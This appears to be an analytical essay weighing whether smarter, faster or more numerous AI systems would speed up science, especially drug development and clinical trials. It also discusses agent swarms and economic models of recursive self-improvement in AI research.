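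Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or altering them precisely, such as CRISPR, which lets researchers cut DNA where they choose. He pictures AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, rather than as a tool for analysing biologists' data. He guesses that such systems could make the key discoveries at least ten times as often. Biology and medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after AI that capable arrives. He doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and researchers rarely get everything right the first time.

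### Three tests for a field

Amodei thinks returns to intelligence are probably high in a field if the same few people keep making its major discoveries, those discoveries could have been made years earlier, and they came from small projects that few people believed in. His examples include CRISPR and mRNA vaccines, which give cells temporary instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus.

Repeated success suggests skill rather than luck. Feng Zhang, for example, helped to develop optogenetics, a way to switch nerve cells on and off with light, and later was among the first to edit human cells with CRISPR. The mRNA vaccines are a less clear example, because they combined several groups' work on the RNA, the fatty droplets that carry it and the viral protein it encodes. Early success also brings a scientist money, equipment and the best students, so repeated discoveries don't prove that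 intelligence was the cause.

Amodei points out that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Much of that delay came from a lack of data. The researchers who noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987 couldn't tell what they were for. In 2005 others found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They could find the match only because databases of viral DNA had grown. Experiments confirmed in 2007 that the system protects bacteria, and the editing tool followed in 2012. A cleverer biologist might have saved some of the seven years after 2005, but probably couldn't have avoided the whole 25-year delay.

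The delay to mRNA vaccines had a different cause, neglect by funders. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter RNA so that the immune system tolerates it, but the first vaccines did not reach the public until 2020. Karikó had struggled for years to win grants. Amodei counts such neglect as a sign that progress could have been faster. He is right, but more intelligent inventors would not have prevented the neglect, although more intelligent funders might have.

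CRISPR also came from small projects. Francisco Mojica, who worked out much of what CRISPR sequences do, was studying microbes from Spanish salt marshes. However, people remember the small projects that succeeded and forget the thousands that didn't, so we would also expect this pattern if small projects rarely succeeded but were cheap enough to run in large numbers. Small projects can also depend on expensive shared resources, such as DNA databases. Although the early mRNA research was cheap, Pfizer and BioNTech needed a trial with more than 43,000 people to show that their vaccine worked.

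Even if the key discoveries came ten times as often, progress might not become ten times as fast. Suppose they account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace. If the two halves simply add up, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. If each discovery has to wait for other work that used to take equally long and hasn't sped up, progress becomes only 1.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Amodei arrives at a tenfold speedup because he thinks the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the tools.

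### Teslo's case against

Ruxandra Teslo has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) argues that trials and regulation determine how fast medicine advances, and that spending billions on faster laboratory research won't change that. Trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug.

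Part of the evidence is Eroom's law, whose name reverses the "Moore" of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per dollar of research halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall, even though the tools of biology improved enormously. Better science alone did not make drugs cheaper to develop, but productivity might have fallen even faster without the new tools. Finding useful drugs may have become harder, since companies may have found the easier ones first and every new drug has to improve on those already in pharmacies. Teslo notes that the decline seems to have eased in the past decade, partly because genetics helped companies predict which drugs would work.

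The case of "baby KJ" is more direct evidence. Doctors saved this infant, who had a rare genetic disease, with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. According to Teslo, the scientists know how to treat the next child but can't easily do so because manufacturing costs too much, partly due to regulation.

### One drug from discovery to approval

The table describes an average drug. The older durations come from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016). The newer ones, for 2011 to 2020, come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. They start at Phase I, so the last column repeats the older figures for the first two stages.

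| Stage | Older estimate (years) | Newer estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of a promising molecule | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | 1 |
| Phase I: safety and dose in a small group | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Phase II: first real test of whether it works | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Phase III: large confirmatory trial | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Regulatory review (older figure includes launch) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
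| Total | 13.5 | 16 |
| Total with instant discovery | 9 | 11.5 |

If instant thinking cut discovery time to zero, the drug would arrive 4.5 years sooner, which is a third of the older total and 28% of the newer one. The real saving would probably be smaller because discovery includes a lot of laboratory work, though later stages also include some thinking, such as analysing results and writing applications. If review and launch also took no time, the older total would fall to 7.5 years, still more than half the original.

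These figures show how long one drug takes, not how many drugs reach patients each year. If AI supplied ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them all, that number would eventually rise tenfold. But the first of these drugs would still take about nine years, so Amodei's forecast leaves time for roughly one round of trials at their present length.

### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

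Amodei expects clinical trials to become much shorter. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, such as the average cancer drug, which extends life by a few months. Researchers need huge studies to detect such small benefits. He thinks a drug that clearly works could get through trials in about a year.

The statistics partly support him. Suppose 10% of untreated patients break a bone within three years, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drug's benefit at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 13,500 people in each group if the drug prevents a tenth of the fractures, but only about 430 if it prevents half. With the more effective drug, they could finish in one year instead of three by enrolling about 1,400 people per group, provided the drug worked from the first day.

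Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, objects that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. The main example is osteoporosis, where researchers can predict unusually well from rats whether a drug will work, and 83.7% of Phase III trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8%. These trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

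The calculation above suggests that quality and speed are not as separate as Teslo presents them, since a much stronger drug allows a smaller or shorter trial. But some of the time can't be saved this way. If a drug takes two years to strengthen bone, a one-year trial can't show that it does, and late side effects don't appear sooner when a drug is more effective. A new drug also has to compete with existing treatments, which makes the difference between the groups in a trial smaller and harder to detect.

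The Covid vaccines are the best example of fast medical development. In January 2020 Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of seeing the virus's genome, and the US authorised the vaccine that December. Designing it instantly would have saved only two days out of eleven months. Development was still far faster than usual, because governments paid for it, companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and the vaccine was very effective. The disease was also so common that enough trial volunteers caught it within a few months. Trials for slow diseases such as Alzheimer's don't have that advantage.

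### What AlphaFold changed

Amodei's best example of AI progress in biology is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment could take months or years, and in half a century biologists had collected fewer than 200,000 structures. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could. It relies partly on the fact that amino acids that tend to change together across related species often touch in the folded protein. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Structural biologists still do experiments, but they can often start from a good prediction and attempt larger structures.

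Drug approvals have not risen in the same way. The main drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 53 new drugs in 2020 and 50 in 2024. It is too early to judge AlphaFold by these figures, since an average drug whose discovery began in 2021 would reach patients around 2034. One reason to expect a limited effect is that researchers can know a protein's shape without knowing whether blocking it will help a patient. AlphaFold also learned from decades of experimentally determined structures, and there is no comparable archive of what happens to people when a drug blocks each of their proteins.

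### How AI-designed drugs have fared

*Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 AI-generated molecules that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023 had succeeded, or 88%, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. But about 40% succeeded in Phase II, which is no better than usual. Newer figures are similar. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies' AI-enabled drugs had a 75% success rate in Phase I and an ordinary rate in Phase II, with too few Phase III results to analyse. Across the whole industry, development times grew until they matched the longest of the past decade.

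*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the contrast to what each phase tests. Phase I mainly tests the molecule, including whether the body tolerates it, and AI is good at designing molecules. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target improves the disease, which AI hasn't yet made easier to predict. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* notes that most AI-derived drugs address well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely, so even the Phase I advantage may not be entirely due to AI.

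A higher Phase I success rate has limited value if drugs still fail as often in later phases. Santoro (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI roughly doubles a molecule's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%, assuming typical Phase III success rates. But a drug that reaches Phase II is no more likely to succeed than before, so twice as many approvals would require twice as many Phase II and III trials. Santoro puts the average cost at about $4 million for a Phase I trial, $13 million for Phase II and at least $20 million for Phase III. With those costs and typical success rates in the later phases, raising Phase I success from 50% to 88% cuts trial costs per approved drug by only about 12%.

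The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that this took about 18 months, instead of the usual four to five years. Testing the drug in people has taken longer. It entered Phase I in 2021 and had promising results from a trial of 71 patients in 2025, but it still has no approval.

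Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closest to approval. BioPharma Dive reported that it had succeeded in Phase II by December 2022, when the drug company Takeda agreed to buy it. Phase III results followed three years later, and the FDA expects to decide in March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, while a similar existing drug did so for 14%. But it may not count as an AI drug, because its developers combined machine learning with physics simulations, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that there is no agreement on how much AI the label requires. According to the tracker, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026.

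Other candidates failed. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Recursion's lead drug showed limited efficacy and that Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial. All these drugs came from the AI of several years ago, so their record is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can design. Trials will take years to show whether the newer models choose better targets.

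### Robots and beginners in the laboratory

Automated laboratories have increased the number of experiments more than the speed of each one. Adam, a robot that Ross King's team described in 2009, could start more than 1,000 yeast experiments a day, but each took up to five days. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 design experiments for an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost by 40%. But it worked in only six rounds, because planning each round required the results of the one before. Projects like these don't show that biology as a whole has sped up.

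Most laboratories still rely on manual work, and AI advice does not easily replace practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. All three of these core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

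AI did help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences or ingredients. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect. The results are compatible with AI making completion anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now far out of date, and tested beginners rather than trained biologists, who could spot a wrong ingredient. Excellent scores on biology tests did not turn into equally large gains at the bench in this trial, but we cannot tell from it how much today's models would help an expert.

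### Can intelligence change the bottleneck?

A sufficiently intelligent system could shorten clinical trials by finding surrogate endpoints, early measurements that reliably predict the outcomes patients care about. Bone density, for example, changes long before enough fractures occur to compare two groups of patients. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which often relies on surrogates, spent a median of 4.9 years in clinical development, compared with 7.2 years for drugs outside the FDA's fast programmes. The two sets of drugs treat different diseases, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap.

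Shorter trials also attract money to neglected diseases. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers drew 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. The FDA nearly always accepts surrogates in trials for blood cancers, but accepts them about half the time for solid tumours.

However, surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. AI could search for better surrogates, but someone would still have to check them against real outcomes. Those checks can be slow even when the science is simple. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density qualified as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque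 approval process rather than a lack of scientific ability.

Researchers can also shorten trials by choosing patients who are likely to respond, because the trials then need fewer people. Cancer drugs developed for patients with a particular biological marker spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs, according to *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology*. Regulatory review took about six months for both groups.

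Better measurement can make each trial more informative. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* describes how researchers developed CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. The first versions killed cancer cells in the laboratory but did not last long in patients. Researchers counted the modified cells in the blood of small groups of patients, usually fewer than ten, and found that the cells were dying off. They added a second activation signal, and the cells multiplied more than a thousandfold. In the trial that led to the first approval in 2017, 82% of patients went into complete remission.

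Teslo takes this as evidence that human trials produce knowledge that reasoning can't, and the therapy's designers were surprised that such a small dose worked. But immunologists already knew that these cells need a second signal to stay active. A more intelligent designer might have included that signal from the start and avoided years of disappointing trials, though only a trial could have shown how well it worked. Intelligence can therefore reduce the number of rounds of testing even when it can't shorten each round.

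Some delays come from rules rather than biology. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that these trials start about twice as fast as in the United States, where the FDA also reviews them. Copying this approach requires no new science, so an AI could speed up its adoption only by persuading governments or making the case for reform clearer. Faster discovery could even lengthen the queue for FDA review. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that the agency will have to evaluate a growing wave of candidates while companies press it to accept weaker evidence.

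Ageing is the hardest test for Amodei's forecast, because a trial that waited to see whether a drug extends life would take decades. Amodei hopes that better animal models or simulations will replace some of that waiting. An AI might also find an early marker of ageing without a new study, because large health studies have already stored blood samples from hundreds of thousands of people and recorded who later fell ill or died. But a drug may not be able to safely change a marker that predicts death, and researchers could confirm that the marker can stand in for survival in a trial only by treating people and waiting.

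## Do more and faster minds make up for the limits of smarter ones?

A developer that can't build a smarter model can still run more copies of the one it has, or run them faster. That could speed up the thinking, which is much of research, but it wouldn't shorten a clinical trial. The number of researchers has grown enormously since the 1930s, so human science offers a long record of what extra minds achieve.

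### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb examined that record in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated each field's research productivity by dividing its rate of improvement by its number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity fell in nearly every case.

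| What improved | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields, counting research on seeds | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7 |
| Soybean yields, counting research on seeds | 1969–2009 | 7.3% | 9 |
| Number of new drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 14 |

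Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. For drugs, Bloom and colleagues find a slower fall in research productivity than Eroom's law describes, mainly because they count researchers instead of dollars, and researchers' wages have risen.

These figures depend on counting progress in percentages. Doubling the transistors on a leading processor meant adding about 2,300 in 1971 and 2.6 billion in 2014. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than 50,000-fold. The choice of unit matters much less for corn, because yields only doubled while seed research grew 23-fold.

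Kording and Marinescu cite this study as evidence that the returns to intelligence diminish, but it tracked a growing number of researchers rather than smarter ones, and the problems they worked on changed over time. Suppose that in a young field an ordinary researcher has a 50% chance of solving a typical problem within a year and a brilliant one has a 90% chance. Decades later the easy problems are gone, and the chances are 1% and 10%. Both researchers are now far less productive, and the brilliant one's advantage has grown from 1.8 times to 10 times but shrunk from 40 percentage points to 9. Falling research productivity is compatible with either description, so it doesn't show how much a smarter researcher would add.

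### The burden of knowledge

In 2009 Benjamin Jones proposed one reason why researchers achieve less than they used to. Each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier of a field, so people study for longer, specialise more narrowly and need larger teams. He called this the burden of knowledge. Among American inventors, age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, and team size by about 17% per decade. Specialists also find it hard to change subjects. Hill and colleagues (2025) found that researchers' work had less impact the further they moved from their previous subject.

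AI avoids part of this burden. Every new human specialist needs years of training, while a company can train a model once and copy it. One model can also know many fields, and Jones suggests that this breadth may let AI overcome a limit on human creativity. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture fits this suggestion, because it used deep number theory to settle a question in geometry.

A group can decide badly when its members each know different things. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four AI agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running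 the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Human committees make the same mistake, so a mind that holds all the relevant knowledge has an advantage over a team of specialists.

But a model that knows two fields may not connect them. Earlier models had read much of the same number theory and geometry without disproving the conjecture. Breadth also doesn't help where progress has slowed only because people made the easier discoveries first. If the burden of knowledge is the main cause of the slowdown, AI should do best on problems that combine distant fields. Researchers could check this by sorting AI's results by the number of fields each one draws on.

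### A hundred tries at one problem

Once a model is trained, the computing used to train it can run many copies. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, and producing a token takes about two. The computing that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore produce about 45 trillion more. That would be enough for about 14,000 agents to each write 100 tokens a second nonstop for a year, not counting the computing they need to read. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* makes the general point that the more computing a model takes to train, the more copies of it that computing can run.

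How much the copies help depends on how likely each one is to succeed and whether they fail independently. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 460 give a 99% chance. If the model can't come up with the necessary idea, p is zero and more attempts don't help.

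But copies of one model are not independent, because they tend to think of the same things. Suppose all the copies settle on the same approach. In the third column of the table, that approach has a 10% chance of being right, and if it is right, each attempt succeeds 10% of the time. In the last column, those figures are 2% and 50%.

| Attempts | Independent copies | Shared approach, 1 in 10 chance of being right | Shared approach, 1 in 50 chance of being right |
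|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 2% |

All three systems would score the same on a test that allowed one attempt per problem, but running a thousand copies would almost guarantee success for one of them and barely improve on a single copy for another.

Copies of an AI model can make very similar choices. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a game together, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their code branch. In another experiment, it asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built either a program that renders realistic images or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, since they will have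 different instructions and histories and will not all be Claude. Developers can also create variety on purpose, as the winner of the First Proof test did by letting its model consult other models when it got stuck.

Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise success. Suppose one of a hundred proposed answers is right, and a checker accepts it but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. About six answers pass, and only one is right. The proof checker Lean removes this problem for formal proofs, but a biologist with a hundred plausible drug targets has no comparable check.

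### What does extra thinking time buy?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how AI agents' performance changes when they can use more tokens. An agent can use them on one long attempt, which gives it time to notice and correct its mistakes, or on several shorter ones. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The tenth doubling adds 512 times as many tokens as the first, so the gain per token shrinks quickly.

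We would expect this if problems vary widely in difficulty. Suppose about one attempt in ten succeeds on a tenth of all problems, one in a hundred on another tenth, one in a thousand on another, and so on. Ten attempts at each problem would solve most of the first group and a hundred would solve most of the second, so each tenfold increase in effort would solve roughly another tenth of the problems.

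The gains look larger when we measure the length of the tasks instead. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, using 20 times as many tokens (50 million instead of 2.5 million) made this about 7 times as long, increasing it from roughly 2 hours to 14. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

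Extra computing helped better models more. One recent model went from about 40 minutes on the smaller budget to about 4 hours on the larger one, a gain of far fewer hours than the best models made. In these tests, extra computing multiplied the ability a model already had more than it made up for a lack of ability. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI explains that more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

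*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* gives a possible reason not to dismiss such slow gains. There may be thresholds, where a $100,000 query solves an open research problem on which a $100 query makes no progress. This would not matter to users who want their emails summarized, but one such answer could be worth far more to a science than the query cost.

### Many agents at once

Running agents in parallel saves time only if the task can be divided. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps in which each step can begin only when the steps it depends on are finished. If a task has 100 equal steps and its longest chain of dependent steps contains 20, any number of agents can finish it at most 5 times as fast as one agent. An agent that thinks 10 times as fast finishes the whole task 10 times as fast, because it speeds up the chain too. Speed is therefore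 a more dependable advantage than numbers, as long as the steps consist of thinking rather than waiting.

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how much is lost when agents work in a swarm. According to *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), he found that a swarm of four used about twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each member used half as many as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Ord also found that 10 times as many agents were worth only 3 to 5 times as many tokens from one agent. If that held at every scale, a million agents would be worth about 700 to 16,000 times the tokens of one. Economists call the same kind of loss among human researchers, who duplicate one another's work, "stepping on toes".

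Some work divides better than this. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* cites results from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.5 model scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% as a swarm of agents on a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The swarm was also up to 4.5 times as fast. Web search is close to ideal for a swarm because each agent can read a page without waiting for another to finish.

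Anthropic compared coordinated and independent agents at finding security flaws in 15 software projects. A swarm of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its flaws were in parts of the code where the independent agents had not been told to look. In the parts both searched, the swarm and the independent agents were about equally efficient. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the swarm's freedom to choose where to look helped more than their similar efficiency suggests.

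Agents did much worse when their work depended on one another's. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and all the games were bad. As the swarms grew, older models completed a smaller share of the work they started, because their changes to the code conflicted. Some newer models avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of its changes accepted.

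### Naam's case against swarms

Ramez Naam, who also argued that most real problems grow steeply harder with size, thinks results like these refute the idea that enough agents add up to a superintelligence. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he distinguishes speed from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems sooner. But in the experiments he reviews, adding agents brought diminishing gains in the difficulty of the problems they could solve, and those gains may have stopped altogether. The models that predict explosive improvement in AI assume far larger gains from parallel work. He finds it hard to see how even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

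The mathematics of repeated attempts supports the distinction, since no number of copies can find an idea that none of them could have. In practice, though, it is hard to tell an idea that is out of reach from one that is very unlikely. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem and that the proof took 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is about 100 years of agent time. Even if a lone agent could have found the same proof eventually, nobody would have waited that long, so speed decided whether the problem was solved at all. But OpenAI did not publish a comparison with fewer agents, so we don't know how many of the 10,000 were needed.

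Naam also extends the measured curves to a billion agents, far more than anyone has tested, and admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. The curves may change, too. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many multi-agent systems relied on clever instructions, and predicted that developers would soon train models to cooperate. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) admits he expected that people would have to design teams of agents as carefully as they design a company, but AI learned to organise the work itself. The jump from at most 36% to about 85% in Anthropic's group decisions suggests that a better model can make a group far more effective. These changes weaken Naam's forecast about future swarms, but they don't contradict his claim about copies of today's models, because in each case the improvement came from better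 models or training rather than from more agents.

### Three advantages that need no greater intelligence

The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, published Naam's essay but doubts that its argument matters much while the underlying models keep improving. In July 2026 he had replied to Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people may already be near the limit of useful intelligence. Smith grants they may be right but argues that AI could still transform the economy because it combines human-style thinking with a computer's capacities.

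One of these capacities is replication. Smith compares it to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city, since a society could turn part of its income into more minds, and into robots for physical work. This argument depends only on an extra mind of ordinary ability being useful, so it's the hardest of his points to dispute. But bottlenecks limit how much extra minds can add, and past research productivity suggests that in science each additional mind may contribute less than the one before.

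Smith's second advantage concerns tacit knowledge, the skills that people have but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could explain how to make them, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. Chinese companies spent four decades learning similar tricks for separating rare earth metals. He suggests that a competitor could equip its own workers and machines with cameras and sensors, and let AI find small improvements to try. This would depend more on attention to huge amounts of data than on brilliance.

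Smith offers no example of a factory that has caught up this way. The method would need many trials on a real production line, and each trial takes time and materials. The AI would also have to identify what matters in a recording of a skilled worker's hands, and what matters may not be visible. The beginners in Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial seldom completed their tasks even with AI advice, though a factory could collect data for much longer.

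The last advantage Smith lists is that AI may be able to use "cloud laws", patterns too diffuse for people to grasp. His example is language. AlphaFold may be another, because biologists never found a simple rule that gives a protein's shape from its sequence. AlphaFold needed a large archive of known structures, so cloud laws are likely to be most useful in fields that already have a lot of data.

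The three advantages are strongest in production, where doing a known kind of task more cheaply is progress. Scientific progress requires discovering something new, so a larger volume of work can be a misleading sign of it.

### More papers without clear progress

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post most of their new papers on arXiv, a website, usually before peer review. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), describes the limit as a stopgap in response to AI and reports that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. Much of the growth therefore probably comes from many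 people who each submit a paper or two, not just from a few who submit dozens.

Nobody has shown that these sciences moved twice as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor call the long-standing gap between the growth in papers and the pace of progress the "production-progress paradox", and think AI could make it worse. If progress is limited by the time scientists have to read, test and absorb new ideas, helping them write more papers won't speed it up. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) found some evidence for this. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 0.1% received 1.5% of all citations. When they published 100,000 a year, the share was 5.7%. Readers who can't keep up seem to fall back on well-known papers, which makes it harder for new ideas to get noticed.

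However, constant progress does not prove that the extra production was wasted. If discoveries get harder, a field has to do more work to keep progressing at the same rate. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip density in 2014 would have been doubling about every 36 years instead of every two if the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level and research productivity had still fallen as much as it did. The growth in papers may have prevented a similar slowdown across science, though some of it surely reflects academics' need to publish.

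AI can also read papers, so reading may not remain as much of a bottleneck as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. A model can compare a new paper with thousands of others, look for errors and bring an obscure result to the attention of the few people who could use it. We can't tell from submission counts whether this works. In experimental fields, though, reading won't settle which ideas are true. Google DeepMind researchers, in work that Clark describes, expect limits on physical resources and testing to hold back AI scientists more than any shortage of plausible ideas. They propose a market in which people and AI systems would compete for the limited number of experiments.

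## Do returns diminish when AI does AI research?

AI research differs from most fields because its output, better AI, can carry out the next piece of research. A new medicine helps patients, but it doesn't make the AI that discovered it any better at biology. When AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Slightly higher returns to intelligence would bring slightly more progress in most fields, but in AI research they could determine whether progress keeps getting faster or gradually slows down.

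### Early arguments

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that outperformed people at every intellectual task, could design even better machines. He thought an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in ability, would "unquestionably" follow. Good assumed that each better designer would find enough improvements to keep the process going.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself, and he treated the question as open. One of his arguments was that natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains for about two million years even though brains use a lot of energy, so the benefits of a bigger brain can't have fallen off steeply. But our ancestors, unlike a machine trying to improve its own design, were competing with one another, and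 a small advantage can bring a large reward in a competition.

In 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten answered Good with an analogy from chess. Since the 1980s computers had become exponentially faster and chess programs exponentially more efficient, but the programs' Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line. If designing AI is similar, the rate of improvement might be proportional to the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. Squaring that intelligence, from 100 units to 10,000, would only double its yearly gain. Over a long time T, intelligence would grow roughly in proportion to T × log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

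Felten's mathematics is correct, but his conclusion depends on Elo points being the right unit. The same straight line becomes an exponential curve if progress is measured in odds of winning. We also can't infer from chess ratings how many more discoveries a better AI researcher would make.

### When does progress speed up?

Economists avoid part of this problem by measuring the efficiency of AI software, which has a natural unit. Efficiency, A, is the inverse of the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months.

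In a simple model, the percentage growth rate of A is

k × L^a × A^(−c),

where L is the size of the research workforce and k is a constant. The exponent a determines how much extra researchers help, and c determines how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves. If AI does all the research, doubling A might let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so that L rises in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a − c). It increases over time if a is greater than c, or in other words if r = a/c is greater than 1.

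If a = 1, the workforce doubles each time efficiency doubles. With c = 0.7, it needs to become only 1.62 times as large to keep the pace constant, so progress accelerates and each doubling of efficiency takes 0.81 times as long as the last. With c = 1.4, it would need to become 2.64 times as large, so progress slows and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

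| | c = 0.7 (r = 1.43) | c = 1 (r = 1) | c = 1.4 (r = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.81 years | 1 year | 1.32 years |
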